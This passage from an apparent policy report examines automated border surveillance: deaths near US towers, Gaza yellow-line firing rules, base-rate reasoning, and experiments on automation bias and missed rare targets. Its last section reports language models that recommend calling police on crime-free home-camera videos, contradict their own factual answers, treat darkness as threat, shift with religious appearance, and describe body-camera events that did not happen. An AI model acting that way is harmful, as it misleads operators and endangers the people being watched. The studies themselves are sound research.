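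Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Investigation Finds Migrant Deaths Near Border Surveillance Towers* (2026) explains that the reporters consider 1,050 an undercount because CBP publishes no complete map of its towers. The count would miss deaths near unmapped towers. The installation dates are also inexact, which could make the total too high or too low, since some people may have died before the nearby tower went up.

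The reporters also accounted for terrain along one stretch of the border, the Otay Mountain Wilderness near San Diego. Over four years, the remains of at least 138 people lay within range of a tower, and the reporters estimate that a camera would have had a clear view of more than half of those spots, according to Newsroom America's *Investigation Finds Migrant Deaths Occurred Within Range of Border Surveillance Towers* (2026).

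### Why range is not proof of a missed detection

Anduril replied that CBP operates the towers after delivery, and that an incident near a tower does not mean the tower missed a detection. The second point is correct. A manufacturer's range is the distance at which its equipment can detect a person when nothing is in the way, and on Otay Mountain nearly half of the remains may have lain behind a ridge or in a gully. The location of remains doesn't show the route a person took, so the person may have been within range for only the last few minutes of the journey. The tower may also have been out of order when the person arrived.

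Breakdowns were common. In October 2024, about 150 of the 500 tower cameras on the southern border were out of service, according to an internal Border Patrol memo reported by The Independent. The committee letter from three Republican House members (Green, Higgins and Bishop, 2024) noted that the committee's sources had given different figures, but it treated the failure as severe.

The 1,050 deaths make up about a quarter of the sites the reporters examined. CBP puts towers where it expects people to cross, so some of the dead would lie within range even if every tower worked perfectly. Judging whether a quarter is a lot requires knowing what share of all crossers passed within range and how many of them agents found alive because of an alert.

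Anduril's reply does not show that the towers worked, either. If a tower did detect Morales, then either somebody received an alert and did not reach him in time, or the software gave him a label that raised no alert. Distance cannot be the reason at 110 metres. Each possible cause has a different remedy, so it matters which one applies.

| Why nobody came | What the tower's log would contain | Remedy |
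|---|---|---|
| A ridge hid the person, or the camera was broken | No track, and perhaps a fault report | Another sensor, or faster repairs |
| The software took people for animals | A track with the label "animal" | A more cautious label, and human checks of rejected tracks |
| No agent answered the alert | A "person" alert with no response | More agents, or fewer useless alerts |
| The person stopped moving and the system lost them | A track that ends in open country | An alert when a track ends without explanation |

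CBP has the logs, if it has kept them, but it does not formally investigate whether its equipment should have detected people who later died. Sources told the reporters that the agency had never audited deaths near its towers, although it has had the means to do so since at least 2015. In the agency's reply, spokesperson Hilton Beckham said that autonomous towers detect and classify people, vehicles and animals and alert agents, and that CBP judges the technology on detection, response coordination, agent safety and mission outcomes. Checking the logs for the more than 110 deaths near Anduril's towers would directly test detection and response coordination, and it would be a small job for an agency that plans to spend about $1 billion on new and upgraded towers.

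### Groups of people labelled as cattle

Current and former Border Patrol agents and officials told reporters about software that classified groups of people as cattle, towers that missed crossings, and too few agents to respond to the alerts that did come in. These accounts establish that the errors happen but not how often.

The cattle error is easy to understand on ranch land. Suppose that of every 100 groups a tower picks up at night, 95 are cattle and five are people. The camera records a row of warm, blurred shapes, and a group of people is three times as likely as a group of cattle to produce such an image. The odds that the shapes are people are then 5 × 3 to 95, or 15 to 95, a probability of about 14%. Software that always chooses the most probable label will label the image "cattle" and be right about six times in seven. This rule makes the fewest errors, but it discards every group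 of people whose image is no clearer than this one.

The system should weigh how bad each mistake would be, rather than aim for the fewest errors. At odds of 15 to 95 that a group is people rather than cows, it should alert an operator if overlooking people is more than about six times as bad as making the operator look at a herd. Here it should send the alert, because a look takes perhaps a minute and the people may be short of water. The same holds on a contested border for a commander who fears infiltrators. The system can report "group of large warm shapes, people or cattle" without claiming to have found people.

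The system can often gather more evidence before it calls a human. A second tower may have a better angle, or the group may cross open ground ten minutes later, where people move differently from cattle. Morales was within range of three towers, so the system did not have to rely on one uncertain label.

Agents who already leave alerts unanswered will gain little from receiving more, and alarm fatigue, as on South Korea's fence, would make the problem worse. GAO's *U.S. Customs and Border Protection* (2026) found a staff shortage on the Canadian border too, where CBP has fewer specialists watching the feeds than its target and no plan to close the gap. CBP wrote in 2022 that it expected autonomous towers to reduce the number of people it needs for monitoring. That can work only if the software discards the right things, and CBP has published no figures on what the software discards.

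### A person in trouble

Even perfect labels for people, vehicles and animals would not show an operator whether a person needs help. Graciela Gómez Hernández, a 30-year-old Mexican woman, crossed the border near Otay Mountain on 14 September 2025 and sent voice messages to her mother and sister as she walked. In the last one, that afternoon, she said she could not go on. Searchers collected her remains about two weeks later. One tower stood a mile away, and a newer one stood 1.4 miles away behind a hill.

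If a camera did record her, the label "person" would have been correct but useless, because it would not have shown that she was in distress, meaning in danger of death or serious harm without help. A surveillance system can detect and classify everyone correctly and still miss distress because nobody has programmed it to check for it.

Distress is easier to infer from sensor data than legal status, because much of the evidence is visible. A person in distress may slow down, fall behind a group, change direction for no apparent reason, lie in the open in the afternoon heat or stay in one place for hours. These signs don't depend on whether the person is a migrant, a smuggler or a fighter. The system can therefore report "person has not moved for three hours, 38 degrees" about an ambiguous civilian without classifying them, and the operator can send help on that basis alone.

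A long stop is an imperfect sign of distress, because people crossing a desert rest in the shade by day, and those who have noticed a tower may lie still on purpose. If 200 walkers a week stop for several hours and four of them are dying, an alert for every long stop would be right 2% of the time. The system could narrow the list by considering the heat, the time since the person's last known water, whether a group left them behind and whether their movement has become erratic. A drone could then look more closely at those who remain. A needless flight is a small harm compared with a death, although CBP would have to find the people to launch the drones.

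An alert also has to reach someone who will treat it as a call for help. The Border Patrol both rescues and arrests migrants, and *911 on the border* (2024), a joint investigation by Type Investigations and High Country News, draws on internal documents, data logs and the accounts of agents and migrants to examine how the two jobs interact. Agents pick up thousands of callers alive, but those rescues often end in arrest. Pursuit by agents can also put migrants in greater danger, and some drown or fall from cliffs. People in trouble may therefore delay calling for as long as they can, which is one reason to send distress alerts separately from security alerts.

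A detection that reaches the authorities can fail in the same way. On the evening of 25 February 2023, a plane from Frontex, the European Union's border agency, spotted a boat heading for southern Italy. Frontex sent the Italian authorities the boat's position, course, speed and infrared images. It reported one person visible on deck and no signs of distress, but also heat from the open hatches, which could mean there were people below. The authorities handled the sighting as a police matter. The financial police, who also patrol for smugglers, sent out two boats, which turned back in bad weather. The coastguard, which is responsible for rescue, did not launch a rescue operation that night. Before dawn the boat broke up on a shoal off the town of Cutro, and at least 94 people died. Prosecutors later charged six officers from the two forces. The heat from the hatches and the state of the sea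 were reasons to treat the boat as a rescue case, even if everyone on board was breaking the law. The 1,497 towers that CBP plans for American coasts will produce similar sightings, and the requirements that GAO describes include no measure of whether a tower recognises a boat in trouble.

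## Gaza's yellow line: when crossing a line counts as evidence

People who cross illegally into the United States usually risk arrest, but in Gaza, Israeli soldiers have shot people who crossed a line of yellow concrete blocks. Several soldiers and officers have said their orders treated crossing the line as sufficient reason to shoot. The army denies giving such orders. A surveillance system could easily apply one, because a person's position is among the simplest things for a sensor to establish.

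### Where the line runs

The October 2025 ceasefire between Israel and Hamas established the yellow line. Israeli troops pulled back to it, and the agreement provided for a fuller withdrawal but set no date. Israel holds the land east of the line, and more than two million Palestinians live to the west, in a strip along the coast. The line lies 1.5 to 6.5 kilometres inside Gaza's eastern border, according to Xinhua's *Israel announces completion of Yellow Line barrier in southern Gaza* (2026).

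The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) began marking the yellow line that month with concrete blocks and yellow poles 3.5 metres high, about 200 metres apart, according to its *What is the Yellow Line in Gaza?* (2025). In January 2026, the Associated Press reported that Chris Osiek, an analyst who works from public images, had found at least four urban areas where the blocks stood several hundred metres deeper into Gaza than the army's map showed. A military official said the blocks were off by a few metres. The White House had published another map, which matched neither the army's map nor the blocks.

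In May the army said it had clearly marked the whole line, but in July it told reporters that it was still marking it, according to AP's *Israel is building a miles-long earthen barrier inside Gaza, entrenching its division* (2026). It has since finished a ditch and earth bank along the southern part, which should prevent some accidental crossings, although in July parts of the barrier appeared to run outside the line.

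The line also moves. Israel held about 53% of Gaza at the start, according to JNS's *IDF troops killed dozens of terrorists along Yellow Line in Gaza*. Later figures were 60% in May 2026, 70% in August and 64% in October. They probably don't all measure the same area, since some seem to include a further restricted zone west of the blocks. In late July, residents and Hamas officials said the army had moved the line forward in at least five places within days, as al-Mughrabi and Hajjaj (2026) reported in *Israel's yellow line, a shifting edge of war pushing Gazans from home*. One Gaza City resident, Assem Dawla, was leaving a shelter for the seventh or eighth time in the war.

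Civilians live very close to the yellow line. In *'Hamas is still working. They are entrenching themselves'*, Green Shaulov (2026) describes visiting a stretch where crowded tents, a busy street and a market were 150 metres from the line.

### What soldiers may do to someone who crosses

Three reservists who served in Gaza between October 2025 and January 2026 described their orders to AP. "If someone crosses the line, you shoot them," one said. Breaking the Silence, a veterans' group that collects soldiers' testimony, heard similar accounts. The army replied that its rules require warnings before force, allow soldiers to act against an immediate threat, and do not permit them to target civilians solely for approaching the line.

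In June 2026, officers serving on the line told the Israeli news site ynet that their orders had recently become more restrictive about when they could shoot. One said his battalion commander had previously told them that any adult who crossed was "shoot to kill". Now they were to follow a procedure for arresting suspects, which allowed at most shots at the knees. *Officers say Gaza firing rules softened near ceasefire line* (Green Shaulov, 2026) reports that, according to several officers, the commander of the Gaza Division explained the change in person. The change followed criticism of incidents in which soldiers shot a Palestinian on crutches and killed two aid truck drivers. The army said the rules had not changed and that it had only clarified procedures.

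Both versions could be true if the written rules never allowed soldiers to shoot every adult who crossed but some battalion briefings did. The soldiers and officers all spoke anonymously, but the reservists were angry about the killings, while the officers wanted the looser order back. Their accounts are more believable because they described much the same order despite these opposite motives.

In July the Association for Civil Rights in Israel (ACRI) asked the defence minister to cancel any order that allowed live fire solely because someone had crossed or approached the line, according to ACRI's *Civilians Near or Crossing Gaza's Yellow Line Face Death* (2026). ACRI wanted soldiers to assess whether each person posed an immediate threat.

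The limits that took effect in August apply to people still on the far side of the line. Soldiers may still fire at once on an imminent threat. They need approval from the chief of staff and the political leadership to strike someone who poses no such threat, as Ben Kimon (2026) reported in *IDF troops fire on Hamas sniper near Gaza ceasefire line*. Officers quoted in ynet's *'Even armed terrorists require approval before troops engage'* said this applied even to armed men deep inside the Palestinian zone. One senior officer denied that the policy put his troops at risk.

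Other soldiers complained that they could now only watch. *IDF troops say they can see Hamas operating beyond ceasefire line* (Ganot, 2026) describes drone footage from 7 August of two unarmed men digging among ruins and passing a bucket between them. A commander called the men Hamas operatives. He admitted that his unit did not know what they were doing, but said it was "clearly not innocent".

He may have been right, since Hamas does dig tunnels and the men tried to conceal themselves. But people who live under armed drones have reason to hide from them even when they are doing nothing wrong, and families who lived there have belongings and dead relatives in the ruins. A useful cue would describe two people digging with no visible weapon and give the place and time, so that somebody could look again the next day or compare the spot with known tunnels. The August rule allows soldiers to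 do all of this.

### Counting the dead

Several organisations have counted the people Israeli forces have killed near the line since the ceasefire. Three of the six figures below come from the UN Human Rights Office, in its statement *Gaza* (2026), its bulletin *Palestine* (2026) and data it gave to Reuters for *UN Raises Alarm over Israel's Killings of Gazans Near Armistice Line* (2026). Another comes from the Humanitarian Country Team, a forum of UN agencies and aid organisations, in *Expansion of areas under Israeli control in Gaza endangers civilians* (2026).

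| Who counted | Killed | Up to | What the figure includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaza Health Ministry, in AP | At least 77 | Mid-January 2026 | Deaths from Israeli gunfire near the line; 62 of the dead had crossed it |
| Israeli army, in AP | 57 | Mid-January | People the army acknowledged killing around the line |
| UN Human Rights Office | At least 167 | 21 January | Reported killings near the line, including by shelling; 26 children and 17 women |
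| UN Human Rights Office, in Reuters | 152 | 5 February | Only killings the office had verified; 35 children and 15 women |
| UN Human Rights Office | At least 224 | 27 February | Recorded killings east of the line or in its vicinity |
| Humanitarian Country Team | 196 | Early April | Verified killings near areas where Israeli forces are deployed; 43 children and 18 women |

The health ministry's count is lower than the UN's for about the same date, at least partly because it covers only gunfire. The UN's verified totals lag behind its recorded ones because checking takes time.

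The army said most of the 57 people it had killed were militants. The UN office said its information raised serious concern that soldiers were killing presumed civilians merely for being near the line. Women and children make up a third of its 152 verified deaths. The other two-thirds were not necessarily fighters, because a man's age and sex are weak evidence of his status. One of the dead was Zaher Shamia, a 17-year-old who lived in a tent 300 metres from the line and was playing near it with friends on 10 December 2025. A military official told AP he was aware that Shamia was a civilian.

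These counts leave out people who crossed and came back alive. The same official said soldiers shout and then fire warning shots when someone crosses, and that many civilians retreat. If so, the dead are mostly people who kept going, did not understand or got no warning. Even if the army is right that most of the dead were militants, most people who cross may not be militants.

### The equipment on the line

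Public descriptions of the equipment give little detail. ynet's *From rubble to trenches* describes a reservist at an outpost east of Gaza City in February 2026 who watched the ruins through a firing slit from behind a machine gun. Rubble and a ridge hid the yellow blocks from him.

Drones, some of them armed, film people on both sides of the line. One fired warning shots to drive off dozens of people scavenging at an abandoned outpost, according to ynet's *IDF: Suspects approached troops beyond the yellow line in Gaza and were shot*. Soldiers who want a drone strike must send coordinates and get approval from their superiors. One of the reservists told AP that soldiers sometimes sent coordinates based on a hunch, or on the last place they had seen someone. The officer may then be approving a strike on whoever has since walked there.

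ynet's *IDF fortifies ‘yellow line’ positions against Hamas tunnel threat* reports that the army has also added unspecified surveillance systems to its posts. The army told AP that the zone around the line has "intelligence and technological assets", which could mean anything from an ordinary camera to software that classifies people.

Israel has more advanced equipment elsewhere on its borders. NPR's *The View Of Gaza, On 24/7 Video* (2016) describes a camera and a machine gun on the old Gaza border fence, which soldiers operated from a room a couple of miles away. The Jerusalem Post reports that the army's regional commands use a system with AI detection and tracking. Neither account places this equipment at the yellow line. No account from the line describes software that decides who is a threat, so the shootings there are evidence about a rule that people applied.

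### What a crossing says about a person

How much a crossing reveals about a person depends on who lives nearby and whether they know where the line is. Suppose 10 fighters and 5,000 civilians live beside one stretch of the line, and on a given day one fighter in 10 crosses but only one civilian in 500. A fighter is then 50 times as likely as a civilian to cross. Yet the day's crossers are one fighter and 10 civilians, so a soldier who assumes that a crosser is a fighter will be wrong 10 times out of 11.

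If the army moves the blocks forward overnight, and one civilian in 50 crosses the next day because the way to the market is now on the wrong side, 100 civilians will cross for each fighter who does. If the line instead runs beside open land with only 50 civilians, and the original crossing rates hold, about 91% of crossers would be fighters. These numbers are invented, but they show that a rule treating crossers as fighters can be mostly right on an empty, well-marked stretch and almost always wrong in a neighbourhood where the line has just moved. Clear marking warns civilians, so it also makes a crossing better evidence that someone is a fighter.

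The army's own account further weakens the case for treating a crossing as evidence of hostility. A commander told AP that Hamas frequently sends civilians as well as militants towards the line, and even across it, to test the army's responses. If so, Hamas chose some of the people who cross because they are civilians. A person Hamas sent to scout may be taking part in the fighting, but a camera cannot show whether anyone sent him.

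Software would apply the rule more thoroughly than soldiers, who miss some crossings when they cannot see the blocks and have to judge others by eye. A tracker with a digital map would catch nearly all crossings, day and night. If the army based that map on the blocks, and the blocks stood 300 metres west of the line it had published, the tracker would flag people who had respected the published line. When the line advanced, the tracker could flag people asleep in their tents as intruders.

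Software trained on the army's records would repeat the army's errors. The entries for 8 November 2025 in the IDF's *Major Ceasefire Violations* use the word "terrorists" for people who crossed the line and approached soldiers, but mention no weapon. Software trained on such entries would learn to make the same inference, as it could have at Uludere, and would score very well when tested against the same log, even where the inference was wrong.

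### The argument from surprise attack

On 7 October 2023, Hamas-led attackers crossed from Gaza, killed around 1,200 people, mostly civilians, and took 251 hostages. Israel had known for years that Hamas was planning a cross-border attack but believed the group was deterred, according to The Irish Times (2025). Israeli commanders concluded that they could not rely on judging the enemy's intentions and had to stop threats well before they reached Israeli towns. In *IDF advances Yellow Line deeper into Gaza, Palestinian reports say* (Ben Kimon and Halabi, 2026), a senior defence official says that defence now begins "deeper inside the territory" rather than at the border fence.

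On this view, a soldier who waits for proof may get it only when the shooting starts. The commander in Ganot's report expected a small group to cross, attack with a bomb or gunfire and run back. In February, attackers fired from close range and seriously wounded a company commander who was guarding work on the barrier. Militants killed five Israeli soldiers between the ceasefire and July 2026. The officers who spoke to ynet in June also feared that Hamas would see restraint as weakness and keep testing the line. They said their superiors believed Hamas was deterred, as Israel's leaders had believed before October 2023.

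This is a strong argument for watching the line closely and keeping troops ready behind it, but a much weaker one for shooting a lone person who crosses. Suppose one lone crosser in 100 is an attacker who would kill three soldiers if nobody stopped him. Shooting all 100 would save three soldiers and kill 99 other people. A repeat of 7 October would kill far more than three people, but it would also look different, with dozens of people or vehicles moving fast in several places at once. Sensors can detect that pattern without determining anyone's status.

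The deterrence argument is harder to answer, because a rule can deter people even when most of those killed under it are harmless. But a commander who shoots to deter others is punishing the crossing rather than using it as evidence. ACRI argues that lethal force cannot be used for enforcement or deterrence, and the rule of doubt protects a crosser whose status is unknown.

Soldiers often have some time to find out more. A battalion commander quoted in ynet's *'The war isn’t over'* said his unit controlled an 800-metre zone up to the line. Someone who crosses there needs nearly ten minutes to reach the outpost on foot, or a little over three at a run. Soldiers working on the barrier don't have that distance to protect them. A man with a rifle can shoot from much further away, even without crossing the line, so the rifle is a more useful sign than the crossing. The army said the sniper whom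 soldiers fired on in August was near the line, and it justified the shooting by the threat he posed.

The system can therefore send an alert at the first step over the line, as long as it doesn't classify the person because they crossed. "One adult, 40 metres past the blocks, came from the tents, nothing visible in hands, blocks moved two days ago" reaches the commander as quickly as "terrorist" would. It leaves time for a shout, a second camera or the arrest procedure the officers described. Arresting someone who might be carrying a bomb puts soldiers at risk, so a commander may prefer to keep them behind cover and use a loudspeaker until the person turns back or shows what he is carrying.

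## Experiments on how operators use a machine's advice

At Uludere, on South Korea's fence and along the yellow line, people made the final decision. An obvious design for an automated system is to have the software handle the clear cases and pass the doubtful ones to a human for a final decision. This corrects the machine's errors only if the human judges those cases independently and reasonably well.

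The main worry is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice against one's own better evidence. It leads people to act on wrong recommendations (errors of commission) or to do nothing because no alert came (errors of omission). The opposite failing, algorithm aversion, is rejecting advice that is better than one's own judgement. Both have contributed to deaths. In 2003, faults in the automated tracking and identification of Patriot missile systems contributed to two accidents that killed three people (Horowitz and Kahn, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, 2023). In 1988, the crew of the American warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of it as civilian (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, *What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026).

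### Random advice in a simulated drone mission

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, put volunteers through 12 rounds of a simulated drone mission. In each round the screen flashed eight grey images for 0.65 seconds each, four with an enemy symbol and four with an ally symbol. One image then came back without its symbol, and the participant had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with the answer, and the participant answered again before deciding whether to fire a missile. The researchers warned participants that mistakes could kill children, but did not tell them that the robot's responses were random.

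The first experiment had 135 participants in a laboratory, and the second had 423 online.

| | Laboratory | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before the robot's advice | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Reversed the decision to fire or hold fire when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |

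After the robot disagreed, the online group did worse than chance. The robot had introduced itself as fallible, so a general warning of that kind is a weak safeguard. Participants changed "enemy" to "ally" somewhat more readily than the reverse, which suggests they took the simulated killing seriously.

In the laboratory, participants who changed their answer when the robot disagreed had been about 49% confident in their first answer, while those who kept it had been about 66% confident. This is a problem for any system that escalates its doubtful cases, because an image that confuses the software will often confuse the operator too, and unsure operators rely on the software most. When the robot agreed, participants became about 16 points more confident, although its opinion contained no information. The American sighting may have made Turkish officers at Uludere more confident in the same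 way.

The task tested memory more than image reading, and participants who forgot a symbol couldn't look at it again. An operator with a live feed usually can look again, so the reversal rates are probably higher than they would be at a well-equipped border post. They may be fairly accurate for an operator who receives only a label and a few blurred frames.

### Aircraft that people could check

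Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries including the United States, Russia, China and South Korea. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy by looking at its wing taper, wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds, they did ten rounds with a time limit of 10 or 7 seconds. In most rounds, an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" then gave a recommendation, which was wrong half the time, and participants could change their answer.

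Participants switched their answers to match the AI in 23% of the rounds with advice. The estimated probability of switching was 20% among people with the least background in AI, 25% among those with a moderate amount and 16% among those with the most. The researchers attribute the higher rate in the middle group to overconfidence among people who know a little about AI. But participants got an average of only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than guessing, so many who switched had little basis for their original answers.

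Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where everyone could check the advice against the picture, the cadets followed wrong AI advice 3.9% of the time and the civilians 9.0%.

Those percentages include rounds in which the advice was right. Counting only rounds with wrong advice, and adjusting for age, sex, AI background and other differences, cadets gave way in an estimated 8.3% of rounds and civilians in 18.2%. These figures understate how often people gave way when the advice contradicted them, because wrong advice sometimes matched a wrong first answer. If participants did as well as in practice, where cadets were right 77% of the time and civilians 52%, cadets gave way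 in roughly one disagreement in ten and civilians in one in three. Both rates are far below those in the drone mission, probably because the evidence in this experiment was on the screen.

The researchers also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, and conclude that military education had not reduced algorithm aversion. The figure looks too high. Only about half of the civilians' 1,592 rounds contained correct advice, so the 718 recorded rejections would mean they turned down nine in ten correct recommendations. The count probably includes people who already had the right answer and kept it.

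The cadets' lower error rate is encouraging, but training may not be the cause. Neither AI background nor practice accuracy predicted who followed wrong advice once the researchers accounted for group membership. Unlike the civilians, the cadets had also gone through the academy's selection, received course credit for taking part, and answered three years later.

### What the form of a cue changes

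To vary confidence in the advice, Horowitz and Kahn described some advisers as having "undergone extensive testing and training" and others as still in testing. The stronger description raised switching towards the AI by only about 1.7 percentage points across the full survey. Among the cadets, it nearly doubled switching, from 4.6% to 8.5%. Kahn and colleagues interpret this increase as a sign of well-placed trust.

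The researchers assigned correct and wrong advice at random, so the "extensively tested" adviser was no more accurate than the other. The cadets responded sensibly to the description of its testing, but that description misled them. A vendor's claim of 98% accuracy could mislead soldiers in the same way if nobody has measured the system where they use it. The researchers described only the adviser's testing history and did not test whether people make better use of a separate confidence figure for each case, such as "person, 60%".

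All of these experiments asked for the human's judgement before showing the machine's advice, as is commonly proposed. People still changed their answers, and did so often in the drone mission, so the order alone does not protect them from being swayed. None of the experiments included a group that saw the advice first, so they can't show how much worse that would have been. Holbrook and colleagues point to an experiment on planning healthy meals in which steps that forced people to think reduced their overtrust. They suggest making people deliberate before they see the advice, or showing it only on request.

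An operator's first judgement is also useful because it shows where the operator and the machine disagree. Suppose software is right about 60 of 100 doubtful tracks and an operator working alone is right about 70, with independent errors. They will disagree on 46. An operator who accepts the software's answer in two out of three disagreements will be right on about 63 tracks, fewer than the 70 without advice. If the system instead sends a drone whenever they disagree, those 46 tracks will get a second look, and the shared judgement on the other 54 will be right 78% of the time.

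The effect of time pressure is harder to isolate. People switched towards the AI's answer about 3.5 percentage points more often in Horowitz and Kahn's harder rounds. Those rounds allowed less time, but they also hid one identifying feature entirely and always came last, so time pressure may explain only a small part of the increase. Participants in the drone mission could take as long as they liked and gave way to the machine's advice far more often. Extra time helps an operator who can use it to gather evidence, for example by waiting for a walker to cross open ground.

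A machine's humanlike manner makes a small difference to how often people change their decisions when it disagrees with them. In Holbrook and colleagues' online experiment, participants reversed 67.9% of identifications when an expressive humanoid disagreed, 68.9% when a machine with the same speech disagreed, and 65.1% when a plain machine disagreed in a text box. Showing a system's advice only as text would therefore do little to reduce these reversals.

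A 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that designs work best when they make people verify the output for themselves, and that simplistic or very demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust. An explanation such as "long object in right hand, see frame 14" gives the operator something to check, whereas "armed, because of carried object" mostly repeats the conclusion.

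Making the software more accurate won't remove the problem either. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera found that people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. An operator who has seen 200 correct labels in a row has good reason to trust the next one and little practice at catching a wrong one.

### Volunteers, soldiers and commanders

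Most of this evidence comes from people who had no stake in the result. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, where people earn more by finishing quickly than by thinking carefully. Three others gave experts a realistic version of their own work and found much weaker bias. The four studies that found no bias also used experts on suitable tasks.

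This suggests that trained image analysts would defer to the machine less often than Holbrook's volunteers did. Kahn and colleagues' result also suggests this, though cadets are students and aircraft silhouettes have fixed features that settle the answer. There seem to be no comparable experiments on border guards or drone analysts judging ambiguous people, where no feature settles the answer.

Professionals' accounts of their own behavior are weaker evidence. In *Robots in the moral loop* (2025), a field study of advisers in ethical military decisions, no participant who worked with a robot mentioned following it blindly, and several said they did not trust a computer's morals. But few people would describe their own decision as blind obedience, and someone who distrusts a machine's moral judgment may still trust it to identify what its sensors detect, which is mostly what a border operator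 relies on it for.

Real posts also have pressures that the simulations left out. None of the experiments included a commander who wanted a particular answer. At Uludere, a lieutenant who said he had taken the group for smugglers marked them with the laser anyway when ordered to. The experiments also lasted minutes, whereas a soldier on South Korea's fence faces alarm fatigue over months. And because every round with advice prompted a decision, Kahn and colleagues could not measure errors of omission, which may occur at a border when the software labels a person "cattle" and never shows them to the operator.

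### When almost nothing on the screen matters

Operators who watch the screen without alerts have a different weakness, because people who search images miss more targets when targets are rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* cites a finding by Wolfe and colleagues that misses rose from 7% to 30% when the share of images with a target fell from 50% to 1%. Psychologists have found the same pattern in searches of X-rayed baggage, mammograms and road scenes.

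Experience does not eliminate the low-prevalence effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that trained radiologists and American airport baggage screeners show it too. Their targets appear in well under 1% of cases, according to *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026). Armed fighters were 0.2% of tracks in the earlier worked example, so the laboratory figure of 30% may be too low for a border, although the size of the effect varies with the task.

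People may miss rare targets because they demand more evidence before they call something a target and stop searching sooner, according to *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue*. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) compared 60 volunteers' searches for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of trials, and attributed most of the misses to lapses in attention (*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*). Shorter shifts might help guards whose minds wander, but would do little for a guard who looks carefully and still assumes that a shape is a deer.

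Automated alerts can reduce the effect by showing the operator a set of tracks in which fighters are much more common. In the worked example, about 1 in 11 alerts was a fighter, though this is still about as rare as targets were in the condition in which Dewis and colleagues' volunteers missed them. Only one of the 9,781 tracks that raised no alert was a fighter. A person who reviews those tracks will almost certainly find nothing, and is likely to overlook the fighter if he does appear.

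The same arithmetic applies to civilians. If nearly every "armed person" cue turns out to be a herder, operators will need stronger evidence to recognise the rare attacker, and if commanders tell them that most are fighters, they will mistake a herder for one on weaker evidence. This is another reason to send each cue with the system's error rate for that sector.

Other remedies work directly on attention. The study of motivation and false feedback found that both reduced the effect, but an army that lied to its guards about their performance would soon lose their trust. Probe trials, which insert known targets into the search, require no deception if the operators know about them. A border post could use recorded crossings as probes, as long as the system marks them as recordings before anyone sends a patrol.

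### When the adviser is a language model

The advice increasingly comes from AI models that can describe a scene and recommend a response. Jain, Calacci and Wilson (2024), in *As an AI Language Model, "Yes I Would Recommend Calling the Police"*, tested three such models on 928 videos from Amazon Ring home cameras. They asked each model whether a crime was happening and whether someone should call the police. Human annotators had found a theft or break-in in 39% of the videos.

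The models almost never reported a crime, yet they often recommended calling the police. For videos that showed no crime, GPT-4 recommended calling them in 11.9% of its answers, Gemini in 38.5% and Claude in 43.0%. In one video, a visitor waited at a door with some papers. GPT-4 found no crime when asked whether one was happening, but when asked whether to call the police, it recommended doing so because he might be stealing mail. GPT-4's rate excludes the roughly four in five requests that it refused to answer.

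Different models gave different kinds of answer to the same video in 30% to 77% of cases, depending on the pair. Each model usually repeated its own answer, so running one model twice would not have revealed the disagreement. The models were 33 to 48 percentage points more likely to recommend calling the police for night-time videos, after the researchers accounted for the activity shown. On a contested border, where porters, refugees and infiltrators all tend to move at night, a system with the same bias would treat darkness as a sign of threat.

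Those models are now old, and newer ones interpret home-camera footage far better. *OpenHome* (Wang, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models on 2,254 multiple-choice questions about 1,118 clips. Each question had four options, so guessing would score 25%.

| Model | Subject's intent | Right response by the homeowner | Counting | Order of events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87.2% | 89.5% | 66.1% | 65.7% |
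| GPT-6 Astra | 84.5% | 86.5% | 61.6% | 56.8% |
| GPT-4o | 51.3% | 55.0% | 33.1% | 38.1% |

The best models can usually recognize when a homeowner should do nothing. They are weaker at counting people and following the order of events. The order of events mattered at Uludere, where the villagers' earlier trip out of Turkey was the best clue to who they were. The researchers, who work for the camera maker Wyze, also reworded questions that their annotators found ambiguous. A high score therefore shows that a model can find an answer when the clip contains one, but not that it will refrain from answering when the clip doesn't. The benchmark also doesn't show whether a model's factual answers and its recommendations still conflict, as they did in Jain and colleagues' test.

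A fluent description can also contain things that never happened. Mustafa and Husain (2026), in *From Weapons to Events*, ran AI systems on 27 British police body-camera recordings totalling 118 minutes. The footage did not support 13.6% of the events reported by the system that did best on most measures. The sample is small and weighted towards serious incidents, so the rate may not apply to fixed towers. The researchers attached a start and end time to every reported event, which would let a reviewer go straight to the footage. An operator who reads "man drops object by fence, 02:14:05" can check the footage for the object before sending a patrol to clear a mine.

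Ambiguity also makes models more sensitive to details that should not matter. In *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models pairs of emergency calls that differed in one detail, and collected 19,800 priority ratings. Religious appearance, such as a turban or hijab, shifted the ratings most, followed by gender and race. The shifts appeared mainly when it was unclear how serious the incident was, and some went against the stereotype. Testing a border surveillance system only on obvious attacks and obvious farmers could therefore miss a bias that affects the people who are hardest to classify.

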